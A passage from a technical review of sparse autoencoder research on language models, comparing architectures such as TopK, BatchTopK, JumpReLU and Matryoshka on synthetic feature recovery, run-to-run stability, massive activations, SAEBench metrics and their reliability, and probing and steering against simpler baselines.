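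The results show that an SAE can explain around 70% of the variance without finding the features. They are consistent with Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which requires exact reconstruction. BatchTopK's failure probably lies in training rather than in what it can represent, because a BatchTopK SAE given the TopK SAE's weights should have reconstructed the data about as well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

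They also call TopK's success an artefact of the simple data, since on Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs did little better on standard benchmarks than versions with some weights frozen at random values. This is weak evidence, because the same paper argues that those benchmarks can't show whether an SAE has found real features.

TopK can also fail on simple data if k is wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained TopK SAEs on artificial hidden states that represented 22 features well. It counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.9.

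| k | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Raising k from 4 to 13 cut the reconstruction loss by a factor of about 34, but nearly nine tenths of the features were lost. A researcher who chose k by reconstruction loss would have picked the worst of these SAEs. L1-trained SAEs with an L0 of about 4 recovered 77% of the features.

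### How SynthSAEBench is built and scored

SynthSAEBench is meant to be more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature has up to four children that are more specific. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. A stronger activation in the parent makes the child's activation stronger. Features are also weakly correlated across the trees, and their frequencies before these rules apply range from 0.05% to 40%.

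The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, one for every four features, because the benchmark's developers believe that SAEs on language models are always narrower than the true number of features. There are two main measures of success. The first is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which despite its name is an average of cosines. A matching algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature so as to make the total as large as possible, and then

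MCC = average of |cos(decoder column, feature direction)| over the matched pairs

An SAE with 4,096 latents is scored on 4,096 pairs, so it isn't penalized for the 12,288 features it leaves out. But Korznikov and colleagues' recovery rate counts every missing feature as a failure.

The second measure treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder column. Precision is the share of the latent's firings where that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent fires. F1 combines them:

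F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.67. An autoencoder can have a high MCC and a low F1, because its latents can have the right directions but fire at the wrong times.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Their lead shrank at the lowest L0 values, where many of their latents died. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came next, with almost identical F1 at an L0 of 20 or 25. L1-trained SAEs generally did poorly on every metric, and Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor latents.

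No L0 gave both high precision and high recall. A higher L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when the features were absent. Supervised linear classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the hidden states contained the information needed for better detection.

When the researchers varied the data, L1 had the best MCC in one unusual case, where each feature's strength differed widely between occurrences. They don't know why. Stronger correlations generally raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents were mixing correlated features.

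### Why the two tests favour different designs

Several differences between the two tests could explain why one favours TopK and the other Matryoshka. Matryoshka SAEs are designed around general features, and Korznikov and colleagues' data have none, so the first group of latents has nothing suitable to represent and is more likely to mix features. The SAEs also differ in width, with one latent per feature in one test and one for every four features in the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so their results can't show that Matryoshka beats it.

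Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest latent.

| Design | k or target L0 | Explained variance | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
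| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka autoencoders came last on the benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found them best. Both teams used hierarchical features, so hierarchy can't fully explain the results.

Width may be part of the explanation. An SAE with 4,096 latents cannot average 0.825 over all 16,384 features, because the features are nearly at right angles and a latent that blended four of them equally would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with each. Either the TopK SAE was much wider than the benchmark recommends, or the average was taken over latents, in which case it measures something closer to MCC.

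The training recipe probably matters at least as much. In the table, BatchTopK explains less variance than TopK at the same k. Bussmann and colleagues found the opposite on language models, which suggests that the BatchTopK SAEs in the table were poorly trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's thresholds for their data and gave each group of Matryoshka latents its own loss for reviving dead latents.

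*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports large gains from such changes on artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, using SAEs with one latent per feature. A new recipe raised BatchTopK's MCC from 0.53 to 0.81 and its F1 from 0.45 to 0.68. For JumpReLU, MCC rose from 0.48 to 0.86 and F1 from 0.33 to 0.85. The changes included resampling for JumpReLU, a decaying learning rate and a different L0. These figures come from single runs, and it is unclear which change helped most because they were made together. But the gains are larger than most of the differences between designs in the table above.

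The two tests therefore don't establish which activation function recovers features best. That would require training all the designs on the same data at both widths and tuning each one separately. Both tests do show that explained variance can be high when recovery is poor. But in Korznikov and colleagues' SynthSAEBench runs, the designs rank almost the same by reconstruction as by recovery, so reconstruction can sometimes indicate which design is better.

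### Agreement between training runs

If a language model has one true dictionary and SAEs find it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* tested this with TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. A matching algorithm paired the latents of two SAEs, once by their encoder rows and once by their decoder columns. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both times.

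When SAEs with 32,768 latents were trained in separate runs on an MLP in Pythia-160M, they shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly, and with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a higher k reduced it. The overlap was higher for L1-trained ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but one unshared latent also had a very good description. It fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other SAE fired on word fragments. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the hidden states in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features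 the model uses.

According to Google DeepMind's researchers, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similar latents in its neighbouring layers are therefore weaker evidence of a shared feature than they appear.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared their individual latents. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own, and unstable if at most 5% did. Most latents were near one extreme or the other. The table compares the designs at a similar L0, all with 16,384 latents.

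| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain L1's advantage. With an L0 of 91, L1 explained 85.6% of the variance, about as much as TopK with k = 32, yet 76% of its latents were stable, compared with 62% of TopK's.

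High agreement between training runs is weak evidence that an autoencoder has recovered the features that are there. L1 autoencoders agree most from run to run, but they did worse than TopK in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* and generally came near the bottom on SynthSAEBench. A likely reason is that the L1 penalty pushes every run to merge the same features, so the runs agree on directions that match none of the individual features.

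An SAE may have found something even when its latents agree poorly with those from other runs. Unstable latents rarely reappeared one by one, but as a group they covered much the same part of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They drew 80 features in general directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, while each latent for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The SAEs found the right plane but divided it up differently, because many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well.

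Unstable latents also matter less to the model. They tended to fire rarely, and on things like punctuation or word fragments. Removing them hurt reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. About 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

### Massive activations

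In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the latents that mattered most to the language model were less reproducible than latents overall in five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. Only 5 to 11% of the top 50 latents had a match in another run, compared with 47 to 63% of all latents.

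They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens, often the first in a text. These values are so large that a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied.

An SAE can reconstruct such a direction, v, in many ways. Suppose the hidden state is 10v. One latent that points along v can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two latents that lean 60 degrees to opposite sides of v can also reconstruct it with activations of 10 each, because each contributes 5 along v and their sideways parts cancel. The pair can lean in any sideways direction, so there are infinitely many solutions. When k is at least 2, TopK doesn't penalize the pair more than the single latent. An L1 penalty does, because the activations add up to 20 for the pair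 and 10 for the single latent.

This also explains why the affected latents seem so important. If a researcher deletes one of the pair, the other's sideways part (length about 8.7) no longer cancels, and the model receives a large vector that was never in its hidden state. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution. In four models, that alone caused 88 to 100% of the damage.

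Each SAE had between 38 and 106 of these latents, about 1% of those that were not dead, and almost none reappeared in other runs. For each design, the next table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that reappeared.

| Model | Variance along main direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
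| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

L1-trained SAEs avoided the problem in every model. Gated SAEs varied a lot, perhaps because their penalty acts on the gate and doesn't directly limit the final activations. To confirm that the missing penalty was the cause, Delisle and Tan added a small L1 term to TopK on GPT-2. The share of top latents that reappeared rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. So a weak L1 penalty can determine which of several equally good codes an SAE learns, although a strong one shrinks activations.

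Massive activations also distort explained variance. The SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction, where nearly all the differences between ordinary tokens lie.

The proposed correction is to subtract each hidden state's component along the main direction, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the models where important latents had been less reproducible than others, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the main direction by up to 34%, partly because a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on that direction at tokens with massive activations. For an already trained SAE, ranking only the latents that don't overlap with the main direction worked about as well, with 77.5–96%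 reappearing.

How serious the problem is depends on how researchers prepare the data and measure importance. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale every hidden state, and they leave nearly the same share of variance unexplained whether or not the main direction is included. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share is typically about twice as large when that direction is excluded. Setting a latent to zero is also a harsh test of its importance. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive activation with another positive value from the same latent, 83% of the top 50 reappeared on GPT-2 even without the correction, compared with only 27.5% on Pythia-1.4B.

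Removing the main direction hardly changes agreement across the whole dictionary. In the TopK SAEs, 44 to 68% of all latents then had a match in another run, about the same range as before. Massive activations explain why the most important latents were so unstable, but most of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found must have other causes.

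## How the architectures compare on language-model benchmarks

No one knows a real language model's true features, so researchers compare SAE designs on tasks a good SAE should make possible, such as describing its latents in words or finding a known concept in a single latent.

### The automated interpretability score

A wide SAE has too many latents for people to read through, so researchers have language models describe the latents and then test the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use a procedure with four steps:

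1. Run a large body of text, here 10 million tokens, through the model and the SAE, and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a second language model some passages where one latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and have it write a short description.
3. Give the description to a judge, also a language model, along with a mix of passages where the latent does and doesn't fire. The judge predicts which are which.
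4. Compare the predictions with the record. The share of correct predictions is the latent's score, and the average over many latents is the SAE's score.

Describing a million latents this way costs about $200.

In an older version, called simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no predictions because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all.

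The judge's task can be easy. In the version Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench, each latent has 14 test passages. Two contain its strongest activations, two are sampled at random with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random text. If the latent doesn't activate on any of the ten random passages, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71.

Vague descriptions can also pass. Suppose a latent fires only on tennis but its description says "sport". Ten random passages will seldom include one about football, so the mistake rarely affects the result. For the same reason, the test would probably not detect that a latent for words starting with S fails to fire on "short".

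Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only a latent's strongest activations tend to be precise but fail to cover its weaker ones. Sampling evenly across all strengths can give descriptions too broad to be meaningful. Their passages were only 32 tokens long, so the method may miss latents that respond to patterns spanning longer text.

Some latents are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its description scored only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues therefore propose separately scoring how well a description fits the text a model writes when researchers intervene on the latent.

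### Early studies with raters and language models

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether Gated SAEs had gained accuracy at the cost of interpretability. Human raters judged whether each of 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B was interpretable, without knowing whether it came from a Gated or an L1-trained ReLU SAE. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). The researchers concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable in interpretability, but not that they were better.

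*Jumping Ahead* found that JumpReLU, Gated and TopK latents are similarly interpretable. Five raters gave 405 ratings across 81 SAEs, or 135 per design. By a rough calculation, a study of that size would often miss a difference of ten percentage points between designs.

*Jumping Ahead* also used Gemini Flash, a Google language model, to score 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs by simulation. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than Gated ones, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so the scores don't show how well the descriptions work on new text.

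Anthropic's blind comparison of 100 latents left out the weakest activations because they look different in Gated and TopK SAEs and would have revealed which architecture a latent came from. Anthropic also automatically scored 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs. A Gated and a TopK SAE scored as well as an L1-trained SAE that was sparser but had much worse reconstruction. The team warned that the test might be easier for Gated and TopK SAEs because they have fewer weak activations to predict.

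Anthropic then designed two tests with more similar answer choices. In the contrastive test, Claude sees two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a certain concept, such as the placebo effect. A latent fires on only one of the sentences, and Claude has to identify that sentence by looking at other passages where the latent fires. This test can show that a latent that seems to represent flowers fires on one kind of flower but not another. In the sort test, Claude sees the passages that most strongly activate each of two latents, then decides which latent another passage activates.

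At the same reconstruction error, the newer designs beat the plain L1-trained SAE on these tests, but the tests could not distinguish the newer designs from one another. Anthropic chose the measures partly because they improved when an SAE's training loss improved, so the measures are not fully independent of the loss.

### The eight measures in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The widths were about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the target L0 ranged from 20 to 640.

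| Measure | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the reconstruction into the language model and measure how well it still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Test whether descriptions of 1,000 latents predict where they fire |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a concept, such as a text's language, on the one latent that best separates texts with and without it |
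| Absorption | Measure how much first-letter information is in latents other than the letter's main ones |
| Unlearning | Force biology latents to negative values when they fire, and check that the model fails questions about dangerous biology but still answers others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, switch off gender latents, and see how much better it identifies the professions in balanced data |
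| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the latents for one class, such as dentists, and check that only that class's classifier gets worse |
| RAVEL | Copy some latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French |

The RAVEL score averages how well the intervention changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the other facts alone.

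### Results by design

Only Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the hidden state without the rest, clearly stood out. With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 between 40 and 200, they scored best on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. Their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, they often had no advantage. They also did not lead on SCR on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts less well.

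Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and p-annealed SAEs were often hard to tell apart. But when L0 was below 100, BatchTopK scored highest on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and plain ReLU SAEs. Most of these differences shrank when L0 was between 100 and 500, though the p-annealed and ReLU SAEs still scored lower.

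ReLU SAEs did worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. But wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best results of any architecture when a classifier could use only one latent.

The absorption result for ReLU SAEs reversed between versions of the benchmark. In December 2024, they seemed to have less absorption than the newer designs. After the team retrained them with Anthropic's improved method, which includes the length-weighted L1 penalty, they had the most absorption of all. The researchers think the earlier SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead.

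### How width and L0 change the scores

Wider SAEs generally had higher loss recovered and automated interpretability scores in every design. Absorption got worse with width, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs showed the same trade-off, with better reconstruction and descriptions but worse absorption, SCR and TPP.

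SCR switches off a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wider SAE. This doesn't seem to explain the decline, because most designs still got worse with width when Karvonen and colleagues switched off more or fewer latents. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause.

No single L0 was best on every metric. A low L0 often improved automated interpretability scores. A high L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. It also improved RAVEL and TPP scores, which were best at an L0 above 400. Sparse probing and SCR scores tended to be best at values in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

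### A ranking without a language-model judge

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without a language-model judge, to avoid the cost and randomness of using one. It uses 5,000 pairs of stories, and the two stories in each pair share a subject but differ in perspective or context. An SAE scores well if some latent's average activation differs strongly between the two stories, and if some latent responds to the subject much more or less than usual. The final score subtracts a penalty based on how many latents are active.

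Gulko and colleagues compared six SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, and TopK and p-annealed SAEs scored highest. The comparison did not include Matryoshka SAEs. The ranking put 77% of pairs of SAEs in the same order as SAEBench's automated interpretability scores, compared with about 50% by chance. This is weak confirmation of either ranking, because Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty in their score to maximise the agreement. The penalty also makes the score favour SAEs with a low L0.

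### Testing the tests

A benchmark can rank designs only if its scores differ more between designs than they do by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench evaluations in three ways. One of the six evaluations is a form of sparse probing added after SAEBench was published. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses each classifier's settings by cross-validation, which tests them on data held back from training.

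The first check was to run every evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE was a Gemma Scope one with 65,000 latents. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single evaluation of each can support, at 95% confidence, is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for having estimated s from only five runs.

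| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Original sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
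| SCR, 500 latents switched off | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents switched off | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 10 latents switched off, the smallest reliable difference in TPP was about 0.04, larger than the average score of 0.025. The figures are only a rough guide, since the standard deviations differed by up to a factor of two among the four SAEs that Chanin tried. They also cover only the noise from evaluating a finished SAE, and retraining the same design adds more.

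### Scores that fall as training proceeds

For the second check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. A sound measure should generally rise as an SAE improves. Scores for reconstruction, both kinds of probing, RAVEL and automated interpretability all rose.

Measured by SCR and TPP, the SAEs got worse with more training. TPP fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were switched off. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when 10 or 20 were switched off, and SAEBench's main results use 20.

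Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each from different random starting weights. They differed only in how many nested reconstructions each training step used, which is the kind of small change that researchers often want to evaluate. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the choice of variant and how much from the starting weights or the moment of measurement. (The same measure with a different number of latents counts as a separate metric.)

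Only seven metrics had a variant share that was above 20% and that chance would almost never produce. Three of them are closely related measures of reconstruction error, and a fourth is the fraction of latents that are alive. The other three are RAVEL, probing on 113 datasets with one latent, and the same probing with five latents. For nine metrics, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

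The metrics agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation between metrics of 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For the four Matryoshka variants, the average was 0.08, so a researcher could find a metric that favors almost any variant.

### Comparing the scores with known features

The third check used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs and compared their benchmark scores with their MCC, which measures how closely decoder directions match the true features. The test could not include automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

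Sparse probing with 16 latents had a rank correlation with MCC of 0.49 when the concept was a single feature and 0.87 when it combined several features. It was less useful for separating good SAEs, because nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on single features even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of about zero. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents, but −0.64 with 500. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features and their exact strengths, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR with 10 latents.

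Chanin also tested two altered versions of a Gemma Scope SAE to see which part of the SAE each measure depends on. The first had a shuffled decoder, so each latent still fired in the right places but had another latent's direction. The second had random weights and the same L0. The scores come from a reduced form of the benchmark and are comparable only within the table.

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
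|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Newer sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so an SAE whose decoder directions are meaningless can keep its full score. Probing still tracked MCC on the artificial data, presumably because a good encoder and a good decoder develop together in normal training. SCR and TPP depend on the decoder but fail the other checks. RAVEL is the only one of the six that both depends on the decoder and gives steady scores, but SAEBench's version of it works only on Gemma 2 2B.

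The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge could get by always answering "no". The original SAE scored 0.790, but its lead of about 0.10 over the random SAE is therefore a better guide to how much its descriptions help the judge.

### Which rankings survive

The reconstruction results are the most reliable. Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other kind of measure, and it ranked the four Matryoshka variants in the same order in all three training runs. There is little reason to doubt that L1-trained ReLU SAEs reconstruct worst at a given L0, or that Matryoshka SAEs lose a little reconstruction accuracy.

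Matryoshka's lead on absorption also stands. The audit left out absorption because that metric tests for one specific fault, but the differences are very large, and Korznikov and colleagues found them on both Gemma and Llama. The lead on RAVEL is plausible because repeated evaluations of one SAE give nearly the same score. But RAVEL scores varied as much between training runs as between the Matryoshka variants, so a small lead from one run would be weak evidence.

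The leads on SCR and TPP should be set aside, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures. With 20 latents switched off, SCR fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs and rose slightly for one of the Matryoshka SAEs, so the gap between the designs depends partly on when training stops. The claim that only Matryoshka SAEs get better at separating concepts as they widen is based largely on SCR. Without SCR, the claim is reduced to their absorption hardly worsening as they widen.

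The sparse probing results, including Matryoshka SAEs' good scores and the ReLU SAEs' win at a high L0, need repeating on the newer version's 113 datasets. With one latent, the original version's scores fell within a narrow range, and differences below 0.035 are not reliable. The newer version separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs well in Chanin's first set.

There is no trustworthy ranking of TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs by interpretability. The raters and judges found little difference, but their tests were too coarse to show that the designs are equal. *CE-Bench* ranks TopK and p-annealed SAEs highly, but this adds little evidence because Gulko and colleagues tuned their score to match automated interpretability scores that barely separate the designs. On a language model, the audit compared only BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with one training run for each setting.

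Claims about small changes within a design are the least certain. Testing the reweighted Matryoshka losses described earlier, for example, would require several training runs and a measure that can detect such small differences.

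## Whether the latents are useful compared with simpler methods

To be useful for a task, an SAE has to beat the best simpler method, and there often is one. Someone who wants to detect a concept in a model's hidden states can collect examples and train a linear probe, and someone who wants the model to talk about baseball can ask it to. Both people already know which concept they want. In other tasks, such as finding out why some headlines get more clicks than others, the relevant concepts aren't known in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that this difference explains why SAEs have failed in some studies and succeeded in others.

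### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, on the hidden state at each text's last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They also passed the same hidden states through a Gemma Scope SAE and trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

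They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. To avoid favoring the side with more methods, they simulated a person who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. With up to 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average AUC on new data. The procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets.

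SAEs brought no average improvement at any training size from 2 to 1,024 examples, though one might expect them to help more when examples are scarce, since a latent that already represents the concept leaves little to learn. They also brought no average improvement when positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, an SAE probe did worse on average than plain logistic regression.

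SAE probes also tended to do worse on test texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task closer to practical safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute.

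Changing the architecture did little to improve the SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka, using SAEs trained for SAEBench. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread between SAEs. Using more latents and a higher L0 both helped. This fits Peng and colleagues' explanation that an SAE loses some of the information in the hidden state, so a probe on the hidden state itself can use more information.

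A weak baseline can make SAE probes look more useful than they are. Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on one dataset when the probe could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when both kinds of probe used only the last token. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to use the whole text, by learning how much weight to give each token, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

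### Steering towards known concepts

To steer a model with an SAE, a researcher adds a latent's decoder direction to the hidden state while the model writes, or fixes the latent's activation at a high value. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it.

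A language model judged each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, so a response that repeats "baseball" forever scores 0. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect the concept in texts, again using AUC.

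| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the hidden states | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
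| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, a very simple method, averages the hidden states of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE on both tasks. Even a classifier that only counted words nearly matched the best SAE result on detection, although Wu and colleagues note that word counts can exploit quirks of the artificial texts in the test.

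The SAE performed poorly partly because its latents were chosen by their descriptions. Choosing them with labelled examples instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable latent often existed under another description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss broader concepts. However, the latents chosen with labelled examples were no better for steering. AxBench tested only JumpReLU SAEs, so it can't show whether another architecture would have changed the result.

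### Choosing better latents

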